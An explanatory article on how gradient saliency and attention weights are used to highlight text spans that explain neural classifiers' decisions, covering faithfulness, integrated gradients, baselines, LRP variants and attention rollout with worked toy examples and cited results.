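# Gradient saliency and attention weights as span-level explanations of text classifiers

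## Explaining a classifier's decision by pointing to a span of text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, "hateful" or "acceptable" to a social media post, or a diagnosis code to a hospital record. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't read the reason for a particular label from the network's learned numbers. One common remedy is to highlight the words that led to the label. A span-level explanation highlights a run of adjacent words that counts as one unit. Researchers use the word "rationale" for any part of a text that a person or a method offers as the reason for a label.

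Explanations need spans because reasons in text are often longer than a word. For example, no single word in "don't go see this movie" makes it a bad review. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) categorizes such highlights as local explanations, which explain one decision on one text rather than the classifier's general behaviour.

A method that picks out spans automatically first needs a score for each word. A neural classifier provides two such scores with little computation. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, and the attention weight is the word's share of the average the network takes over the text.

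### From words to a probability

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. A part of the network called the encoder then computes a new vector for each position, usually using information from the surrounding words.

A long text now has many vectors and a short one has few, while the final step needs exactly one. Attention solves this with a weighted average. The network computes a raw score for every position, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. This operation, the softmax, yields positive weights that sum to one. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out the remaining steps for a standard classifier of this type. Write h₁ to hₙ for the encoder's vectors, α₁ to αₙ for the attention weights and θ for a final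 vector of learned numbers. With two classes, the output is

z = θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the logit, the classifier's raw score for a class, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. A logit of zero gives a probability of one half, and larger logits push the probability towards one. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the first line has an equivalent form:

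z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ, where vᵢ = θ · hᵢ

The number vᵢ is the evidence that position i holds for the class before any weighting.

A toy classifier, invented here to illustrate the arithmetic, takes the input "a dull plot , superb acting" and computes a score for the class "positive".

| Token | Attention weight | Evidence for "positive" | Weight × evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
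| dull | 0.20 | −2 | −0.40 |
| plot | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| superb | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| acting | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.45 |

The toy classifier labels the text positive by a modest margin, with a logit of 0.45 and a probability of 0.61. The largest attention weight is on the comma, which provides no evidence.

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. If the evidence of "superb" rises from 3 to 3.1 and nothing else changes, the logit rises from 0.45 to 0.475, a rate of 0.25 per unit. The probability rises less, from 0.611 to 0.617, because the formula for p shrinks the change. In a real network, the input for a word is a vector with many coordinates, each with its own derivative. The list of these derivatives is the gradient for that word. Gradient saliency turns the list into one score per word, using one of several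 methods.

The toy is simpler than a real classifier in two ways. Its attention weights are fixed, whereas a trained network computes them from the words, so changing a word can change the weights too. Each evidence value in the toy also depends on one token, but real models mix information between words before the last layer. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the vector that receives a large attention weight may already contain information from other words. A weight of 0.30 on a comma could then reflect information the encoder stored there, perhaps a summary of the whole first clause.

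### Where highlighting came from

People marked rationales before neural networks produced them. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight the words and phrases in a film review that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it. One annotator marked 1,800 reviews, averaging about 8.5 rationales each. The rationales were meant to improve training, not to explain a finished model. The training procedure required the classifier to be less confident about a review when a rationale was removed, and accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Zaidan and colleagues also cautioned that the marked phrases "need not correspond to machine learning features".

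Gradient highlights came from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. Near any one image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and that function's weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass through the network yields all of them, and plotting their sizes gives a saliency map. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to text, with word vectors in place of pixels. For "I hate the movie", all three of their networks gave "hate" a high score. On the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network gave its high scores to words in the second clause, yet it labelled the whole sentence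 very negative and the second clause alone positive. The first clause must therefore have influenced the label much more than its scores suggested.

Attention heatmaps began in machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that computes new attention weights over the source sentence for each word it produces. A grid plot of the weights links the French "zone" to the English "Area", although the two words are at opposite ends of their phrases. A bilingual reader can check these links against known translations, but a heatmap over a film review is harder to check because there is no comparable reference for which words a particular classifier should have used.

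### Who uses span explanations

Content moderators have to judge many posts quickly, so highlights are useful to them largely for the time they save. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 professional moderators from Snapchat judge 2,400 posts in three formats: the post alone, the post with the relevant policy rule, and the post with tagged spans showing the target and type of abuse. The tagged spans cut decision time by 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no loss of accuracy. The policy rule had no measurable effect on speed. Afterwards, 84% of the moderators said they preferred the tagged version.

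Those spans came from human annotators, however. The best model at the time for producing them reached an F1 score (a combined measure of omissions and false alarms) of only about 53%, and Calabrese and colleagues judged that so many errors would hide the effect they wanted to measure. For realism, they still gave a tenth of the posts wrong explanations. The experiment is good evidence that mostly correct spans with labels attached help experienced moderators. It doesn't show how much a bare highlight from gradients or attention would help.

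For clinical coders, the difficulty is the length of the records. They translate a patient's record into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and auditing. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) collected 150 discharge summaries averaging about 1,690 tokens, and medical professionals marked evidence for nearly 15 codes per summary. The evidence might be a direct mention such as "type 2 diabetes", a medication or part of a sentence. Someone checking a suggested code wants to go straight to the evidence for it.

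Attention is the usual source of highlights in this field. Li and colleagues test the faithfulness of attention highlights from three ICD classifiers, whose final steps are much like the toy's. Each classifier computes a separate set of attention weights for every code, takes the weighted sum of the token vectors, and passes a dot product through the same function that turns z into p. The most heavily weighted tokens then serve as the rationale. Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anatomy of Evidence* that transparency in this field matters to both coders and regulatory bodies.

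Auditors look for shortcuts, which are surface patterns that accompany a label in the training data but have no bearing on the task. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 with the label "contradiction", meaning that the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word is present. A classifier trained on the data may or may not use this association.

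Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether classifiers depended on patterns associated with particular labels. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. Of ten patterns, BERT, a widely used pretrained network, depended on nine, and RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same sentence pairs, depended on six. An auditor who knew only the data would have suspected both networks equally, so auditing requires explanations of the particular model.

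### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlighted span can convince a reader and still misrepresent how the classifier made its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction.

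In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) show that a classifier can be accurate while relying on irrelevant words. Their classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen messages right. To explain its predictions, they used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of one text. The important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

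A person marking the atheist passages in a message would not choose "Posting". If one highlight marked a sentence about the existence of God and another marked the word "Posting", most readers would find the first a better explanation. But if "Posting" drove the prediction, the theological highlight is unfaithful, and it would lead readers to trust a classifier likely to fail on messages from other sources. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, because the test messages came from the same collection and shared its quirks. LIME's output alone does not prove that the classifier used the word, because LIME is itself an approximation. The lopsided counts make it very likely, and a rewriting test like the one in *UNMASK* could check it directly.

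Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case. For the same reason, they reject human opinion as a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

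Better performance by users does not show that highlights reflect how the classifier works either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though none of the highlights would reflect how the classifier worked. The seconds that Snapchat's moderators saved likewise measure usefulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) counts as a third quality, called utility.

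Similarly, overlap with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on those passages, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) observe in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales. How much this limit matters depends on the user. Beckh and colleagues report that the evidence extracted by current ICD coding systems overlaps highly with the evidence in a human-annotated dataset, which helps a coder who wants to find the right paragraph. A model developer needs faithfulness above all, because the model may not work the way human intuition expects. Bastings and Filippova argue that researchers studying attention as explanation mostly have a developer in mind, usually without saying so.

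Nobody can observe a network's reasoning in readable form, so tests of faithfulness are indirect. The most common tests remove the highlighted words, or keep only those words, and measure how the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests, and heatmaps in general, rely on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute to the decision independently of one another. The toy classifier satisfies this assumption exactly, because its logit is a sum of six products. Ordinary language often violates it, as in "not bad", where the effect of "bad" depends on the word before it.

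Any explanation only approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that critics will always be able to find an input on which a given method fails, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. The field has not agreed on how to measure this. In 2026, Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

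## Scoring words by gradient

To score words by gradient, a developer runs the classifier on a text, picks one number from its output, and computes that number's gradient with respect to every word in a single backward pass. The base version of BERT represents each token with 768 numbers, so the developer also has to choose a rule for reducing 768 derivatives to one score. Both choices affect which words are highlighted.

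### Choosing the output

The developer can differentiate the logit z, the probability p or log p, usually for the class that the model predicted. The choice rarely matters for a two-class classifier with a single logit, such as the toy. By the chain rule, the gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), and the gradient of log p is the gradient of z multiplied by 1 − p. In the toy, where p is 0.61, these factors are 0.24 and 0.39. Each factor is the same for every word, so the ranking of the words does not change.

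*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared logits with probabilities on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The results agree with the algebra. Switching between the two made a real difference only for integrated gradients, which combines gradients from many points with different values of p.

The choice matters more when each class has its own logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out this amount can be any function of the input. Suppose the toy classifier had two logits, 0.45 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and someone added five times the comma's evidence to both. The probabilities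 would stay the same for every text, but the derivative of the "positive" logit with respect to the comma's evidence would rise from 0.30 to 5.30, and a sensitivity map would highlight almost only the comma.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the alteration on an image classifier. Afterward, a heatmap computed from the logits no longer showed where the soccer ball was in a photograph, while the heatmap computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The problem can also arise without tampering, because two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients, according to *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

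Simonyan and colleagues nevertheless used the logit when they generated images to represent a class, because an image can get a high probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. But a reader who wants a decision explained usually wants to know why the model chose one class over another. The difference between two classes' logits keeps that comparison and cancels anything added to both. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses errors by large language models, starts its backward pass from such a difference. The toy model's single logit is already a difference of this kind, since it measures "positive" against "negative".

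### From a gradient to a score

Here f is the chosen output, xᵢ is the vector of word i, and gᵢ is the gradient of f with respect to xᵢ. Integrated gradients also needs a neutral input b, which represents a text without information.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | √(gᵢ₁² + gᵢ₂² + … + gᵢd²) | How strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's vector |
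| Gradient times input | gᵢ · xᵢ | A first-order estimate of the word's contribution |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of gᵢ on the straight path from b to x) | The word's share of the change from f(b) to f(x) |

The norm has no sign because it squares each coordinate, so the gradients (3, −4) and (−3, 4) both have a norm of 5. Sensitivity has no natural sign anyway, since a small step in one direction raises the output and the opposite step lowers it. A map of gradient norms can therefore highlight "dull" and "superb" equally in a positive review, and the reader can't tell which word counted against the label.

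Other ways of reducing the vector are common. Li and colleagues used absolute values, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest magnitude among a pixel's colour channels. Some later work averages the raw coordinates, which gives the score a sign but lets large positive and negative derivatives cancel. For example, (3, −4) averages to −0.5. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, the sum of absolute values performed about as well as the L2 norm, and the raw average performed far worse on BERT.

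Bastings and Filippova use "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for the effect of the word that is actually there. In the toy example, if we treat each word's evidence as its input and hold attention fixed, the derivative of the logit with respect to each input is that word's attention weight. The logit is therefore most sensitive to evidence at the comma, which has a weight of 0.30, even though the comma has no evidence.

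Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the evidence present. In the toy model, this reproduces the "weight × evidence" column of the earlier table, which sums to the full logit of 0.45. The method is exact here because the model is linear once attention is fixed. In a real network, it estimates how far the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

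Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived the same product differently. A network can look up a word's vector by multiplying its table of vectors by a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position in the table. The derivative with respect to that 1 is the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector, so the score measures the effect of having slightly more or less of the word. They differentiated the training loss, using the inverse of the network's prediction as the label. They ranked by the size of the derivative, so their scores had no sign either.

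Denil and colleagues applied the method to whole sentences in film reviews, using a network with a separate vector for each sentence. They kept the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences and gave them to a simple word-count classifier trained on full reviews. The classifier was 82.8% accurate on these sentences, 83.0% on the full reviews and 73.2% on a random fifth of the sentences. The selected sentences therefore contained the information needed to predict the label. But the second classifier is a different model, so the result is weaker evidence that the first network relied on those sentences.

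### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient is the slope of the output at a single point, and that slope may be close to zero even if the word was decisive. This happens because the output flattens near its extremes, which is called saturation. Suppose a text has one word, which gives a logit of 6. The probability is 0.9975, and its slope with respect to the logit is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. Gradient times input then gives the word a score of 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. But an input of 0 would have given a probability of 0.50, so the word raised the probability by almost 0.50.

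*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the slope along the path from the neutral input to the real one and multiplies that average by the distance between them. In the example, the slope starts at 0.25 and falls towards zero. Its average multiplied by the distance of 6 is 0.9975 − 0.5, or about 0.50.

Differentiating the logit would have avoided the problem in this example, because the logit doesn't flatten. Saturation in the last step also shrinks every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can affect some words' scores but not others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat.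 At x = 2 the gradient is 0, while integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives 1.

The scores from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(b). This property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it gives meaning to the size and sign of each score. A score of 0.20 means that the word accounts for 0.20 of that difference, in the same units as the output, whereas a gradient norm can't be interpreted this way.

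Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. In practice a program replaces the exact average with an average over m points:

scoreᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵢ(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m

The saturated example gives 0.37 with six points and 0.485 with sixty, instead of 0.50. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5%, though their translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum with f(x) − f(b) and adding points if the two disagree.

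Even when the credit assigned to the inputs adds up to the correct total, its division among them can be debatable. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3, and the neutral input is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller at every point on the path. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

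### The neutral input

Text has no obvious neutral input comparable to a black image for a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for every word and admit that it doesn't correspond to any valid text. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector represents no importance at all. They also advise checking that the model's output for the neutral input is close to zero. Common alternatives to the zero vector are BERT's vectors for a masked word and for padding.

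Bastings and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained BERT on data in which an inserted token determined the label, and counted how often each method ranked that token first. These are the shares for integrated gradients computed from the logit:

| Neutral input | Short review sentences | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
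| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The padding token is the best neutral input for integrated gradients on short sentences and the worst on full reviews. With the zero vector, integrated gradients gave the same results as gradient times input, even with 1,000 extra gradient computations. With the mask token, using the probability instead of the logit lowered the three shares to 0.48, 0.80 and 0.28 or less. The gradient norm, which needs no neutral input, did at least as well as integrated gradients on all three datasets.

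*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which deals with images, likewise found that integration-based methods do better on logits. It found no consistent difference for plain gradients.

Gradient times input also implicitly uses zero as its neutral input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the effect by comparing two networks that classify handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The networks make identical predictions and have the same plain gradients, but gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero each give different maps for the two networks.

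The same thing happens in the toy example if every evidence value is one unit higher and the classifier subtracts 1 at the end. The logit is still 0.45, but the comma now contributes 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, more than "acting" at 0.10 × 2 = 0.20. Integrated gradients avoids this if the neutral input also moves up by one unit. Anyone explaining a text classifier therefore needs a reason for the choice of zero point, and the coordinates of learned word vectors rarely provide one.

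### Noise, vectors between words, and punctuation

In a deep network, the gradient can change sharply between nearby inputs, so its value at one point may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a word. This weakness is severe in some large models. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested gradient times input on the language model Gemma-2 9B. Comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed, was only 0.00 to 0.08 on five of six datasets.

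The usual remedy is to average gradients. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) treats integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several copies of the input with random noise added, as improved versions of the plain gradient. On Gemma-2 9B, integrated gradients raised comprehensiveness to between 0.20 and 0.38, but it doesn't help reliably. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, its comprehensiveness was 0.00 for both film reviews and hate speech, where gradient times input reached 0.42 and 0.49.

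Architecture may also matter. Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm worked much better on BERT than on their LSTM. They suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, make the gradients less noisy.

Averaging doesn't solve a more basic problem, which is that words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. Denil and colleagues' vocabulary had 29,493 entries, so only 29,493 points in their space of word vectors corresponded to a word. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny step from one of these points to a point that matches no word and that the network was not trained on. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also compute most of their gradients at such points. Whether these gradients predict the effect of deleting or replacing a word has to be tested, and the answer varies from model to model.

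Users also notice high scores on full stops, articles and the special markers that BERT adds to a text. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) groups film reviews by their highest-scoring words under the gradient norm, and removes special markers and punctuation from its reported lists of top terms. The remaining words were informative, and one group consisted almost entirely of reviews with a numerical rating such as "3 out of 10", which reveals the label.

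Such cleaning makes lists easier to read, but it can discard real evidence. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained small models to recover facts about a sentence from BERT's vectors, and scored each token with a form of gradient times input. When the task was to estimate the sentence's length, full stops and the end-of-sentence marker had the highest scores in the upper layers. The vectors of these tokens still held information about their position, which other frequent tokens had largely lost by then. The last token's position is a good clue to the sentence's length, so the scores were reasonable.

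Articles had high scores when the task was to tell whether the object of a sentence was singular or plural, and "a" is a sign of the singular. These scores were for vectors inside BERT, not for the input words. In a sentiment classifier, a high score on a comma could also reflect stored information, or it could be noise, and the saliency map alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Backward passes for large transformers

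BERT and today's large language models are transformers, networks with many layers of attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. Products of queries and keys give the raw attention scores, and the layer uses the resulting weights to average the values. Recent work keeps the single backward pass but changes how it propagates derivatives through these steps.

Much of the work on scoring words by gradient builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer according to how much each input contributed. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) and *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* compute LRP as gradient times input with altered local derivatives, so standard software can do it in one pass.

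One alteration to the gradient corrects double counting when two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query of 12 and by 5 to give a key of 15, and the product of the query and key is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. Dividing the gradient by 2 at each product corrects this. The correction affects rankings as well as totals, because a signal through a query or key passes through two products in an attention layer, while a signal through a value passes through only one.

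The softmax causes another distortion, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. Removing the first score makes the softmax shift its weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. Only removing both scores brings it to 0. The gradient for each of these scores is also close to zero, although together they determine the output. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

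Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) computes the softmax normally on the forward pass. On the backward pass it uses a flatter version of the weights, which keeps the softmax gradients from vanishing. It also halves the gradient at products and treats the scaling factor in each normalization step as a constant. The table gives the GIM paper's results for Llama-3.1 8B. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers, published in 2024. Sufficiency is the fall in probability when only the highlighted words remain, so lower is better.

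| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Hate speech: comprehensiveness | Hate speech: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| AttnLRP | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GIM | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Both modified methods perform much better than the older ones and about as well as each other. The hate-speech figures deserve slightly less weight, because Edin and colleagues used that dataset, with a different model, to choose how much to flatten the softmax. When they switched off GIM's parts one at a time, the halving and the fixed scaling factor usually mattered more than the softmax change. On film reviews with Llama-3.2 1B, comprehensiveness fell from 0.71 to 0.62 without the halving, to 0.63 without the fixed factor, and only to 0.68 without the softmax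 change.

Software may differ from the published method in ways that matter. PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical models, includes GIM and applies all the changes relevant to its own networks, but then sums the coordinates of each token's gradient without multiplying them by the token's vector. This sum is a constant multiple of the raw average that did badly in the planted-token tests on BERT.

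Researchers disagree about whether gradients should pass through the attention weights. CP-LRP, an earlier variant of LRP, holds the weights constant and sends all the credit through the values, as the toy calculation does. AttnLRP splits the credit equally between weights and values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the logit changes when one token is hidden. On short review sentences with BERT, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full reviews, the two LRP variants were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

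You et al. also show that equal splitting depends on how a programmer writes the calculation. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the credits are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Integrated gradients doesn't have this defect, because it depends only on the function the network computes. But its correlation with leave-one-out is −0.05, so avoiding the defect is not enough to make a method agree with leave-one-out.

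Edin and colleagues object that holding attention constant discards potentially crucial information. Their account of self-repair also gives a reason to doubt leave-one-out as a standard, because hiding one of two words that provide the same evidence may change little. Removal tests that delete many words together are closer to the joint effect that GIM approximates, so they favour GIM. Edin and colleagues accept that neither the individual effect nor the joint effect is always the right one to estimate. A developer who wants to know what one edit would do needs the individual effect, while someone looking for all the evidence behind a label needs the joint effect, since repeated evidence may otherwise go unmarked.

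## Scoring words by attention

A classifier computes its attention weights every time it labels a text, so a developer can read them off without a backward pass. In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) timed several methods on BERT. Scoring a film review took about 0.009 seconds with attention, 3.5 seconds with integrated gradients and 27 seconds with LIME. A plain gradient needs only one backward pass, so attention saves much less time over it. Bastings and Filippova do not consider speed a strong reason to prefer attention.

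### One attention layer over a recurrent network

The simplest case is a classifier with one attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM, the design that dominated early research on attention as explanation. One LSTM reads the text from left to right and another from right to left, and the vector hᵢ combines their results at position i. The attention layer then gives each position a raw score:

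sᵢ = u · tanh(W hᵢ)

The matrix W and the vector u are learned, and tanh maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. The softmax turns the raw scores into the weights α₁ to αₙ. Each token has exactly one weight, so there is no choice about which number to use as its score.

However, the attention weight applies to the vector hᵢ, which can already contain information from other words. With two LSTMs, the comma's vector can draw on all six tokens of the toy sentence. The attention weight describes only the step after this mixing, whereas a gradient with respect to the input words accounts for the mixing because the backward pass runs through the LSTMs to the word vectors.

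### Choosing a layer, a head and a row

A transformer has many attention weights for each token. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads, which are separate attention computations with their own learned parameters. Every head produces a square table with one row and one column per token. Each row holds the weights used to compute the new vector at one position, and these weights sum to one. BERT adds a marker called CLS at the start of a text and a separator at the end, so the toy sentence would have eight tokens. The 144 heads would then produce 144 tables of 64 weights, or 9,216 weights in all.

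The usual classifier uses only the final vector of the CLS marker, so in the last layer only the CLS row can affect the label. *Enjoy the Salience* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) uses this row, averaged over the heads, but the vectors entering the last layer have already been through eleven rounds of mixing. According to Mylonas and colleagues, the most common choice in the literature is to average the tables over all heads and layers and then take the CLS row. This average includes the early layers, where a vector still corresponds more closely to its own word. But it ignores indirect routes, such as information that moves from "dull" to the comma in one layer and from the comma to the CLS marker in the next.

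A word's score also depends on how the attention heads are combined. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, observe that heads often concentrate on different parts of a text, and that the average and the maximum over heads can give very different explanations. For example, a word with a weight of 0.60 in one of twelve heads and zero in the others has an average of 0.05. A word with a weight of 0.06 in every head has a higher average but a far lower maximum.

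Mylonas and colleagues compared many of these options. For both heads and layers, they averaged the tables, multiplied them or selected a single one. They then took the CLS row, the CLS column (the weight each token's row gives to the marker), the column averages or the column maxima. For BERT this makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible explanations of one prediction. For each text, they checked which option best matched human-marked rationales. Averaging over layers was best in 36% of cases, averaging over heads in 27% and the CLS row in 43%, so none of these standard choices was best for most texts.

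Their own method tries all the combinations on each text and keeps the one that does best on a removal test. On film reviews, this raised the test score from 0.132 for the standard choice to 0.242. Some of that gain is automatic, because the method selects explanations using the same test that is used to score them. Agreement with human-marked words, which played no part in the selection, rose only from 0.176 to 0.188. The search also took 132 seconds per review, which removes attention's speed advantage.

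*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with a small trained network. For each token, the network takes the 12 weights from the CLS row and the 12 from the CLS column of BERT's last layer and predicts whether a person would mark the token. Trained on sentiment and grammar data and tested on hate speech, it reached an F1 of 0.473 against human rationales, compared with 0.396 for the best of thirteen other methods. This is a gain in plausibility. The network is trained to find words that people consider important, so it could miss a shortcut that the classifier uses but people would never mark.

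### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. Rollout first accounts for the residual connection around each attention step. If W is a layer's table averaged over heads and I is the table that gives every token a weight of 1 on itself, the adjusted table is

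A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Rollout then multiplies the adjusted tables of all the layers. Each entry in the resulting table is the total strength of all routes from one input word to one final position, where the strength of a route is the product of the weights along it.

A two-layer example has three tokens: the CLS marker, the comma and "dull". In layer 2, the CLS row has a weight of 0.8 on the comma and 0.2 on "dull". In layer 1, the comma's row has all its weight on "dull", and each other token's row has all its weight on that token. After the adjustment, the CLS row in layer 2 has 0.5 on CLS, 0.4 on the comma and 0.1 on "dull". The comma's row in layer 1 is split equally between the comma and "dull", so each receives 0.2 of the 0.4. Adding the 0.1 already on "dull" gives rollout scores of 0.2 for the comma and 0.3 for "dull", although the last layer alone gave the comma four times the weight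 of "dull".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token, measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and computed the rank correlation between these effects and the attention scores from the CLS row. Their other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from a final position to each word.

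| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

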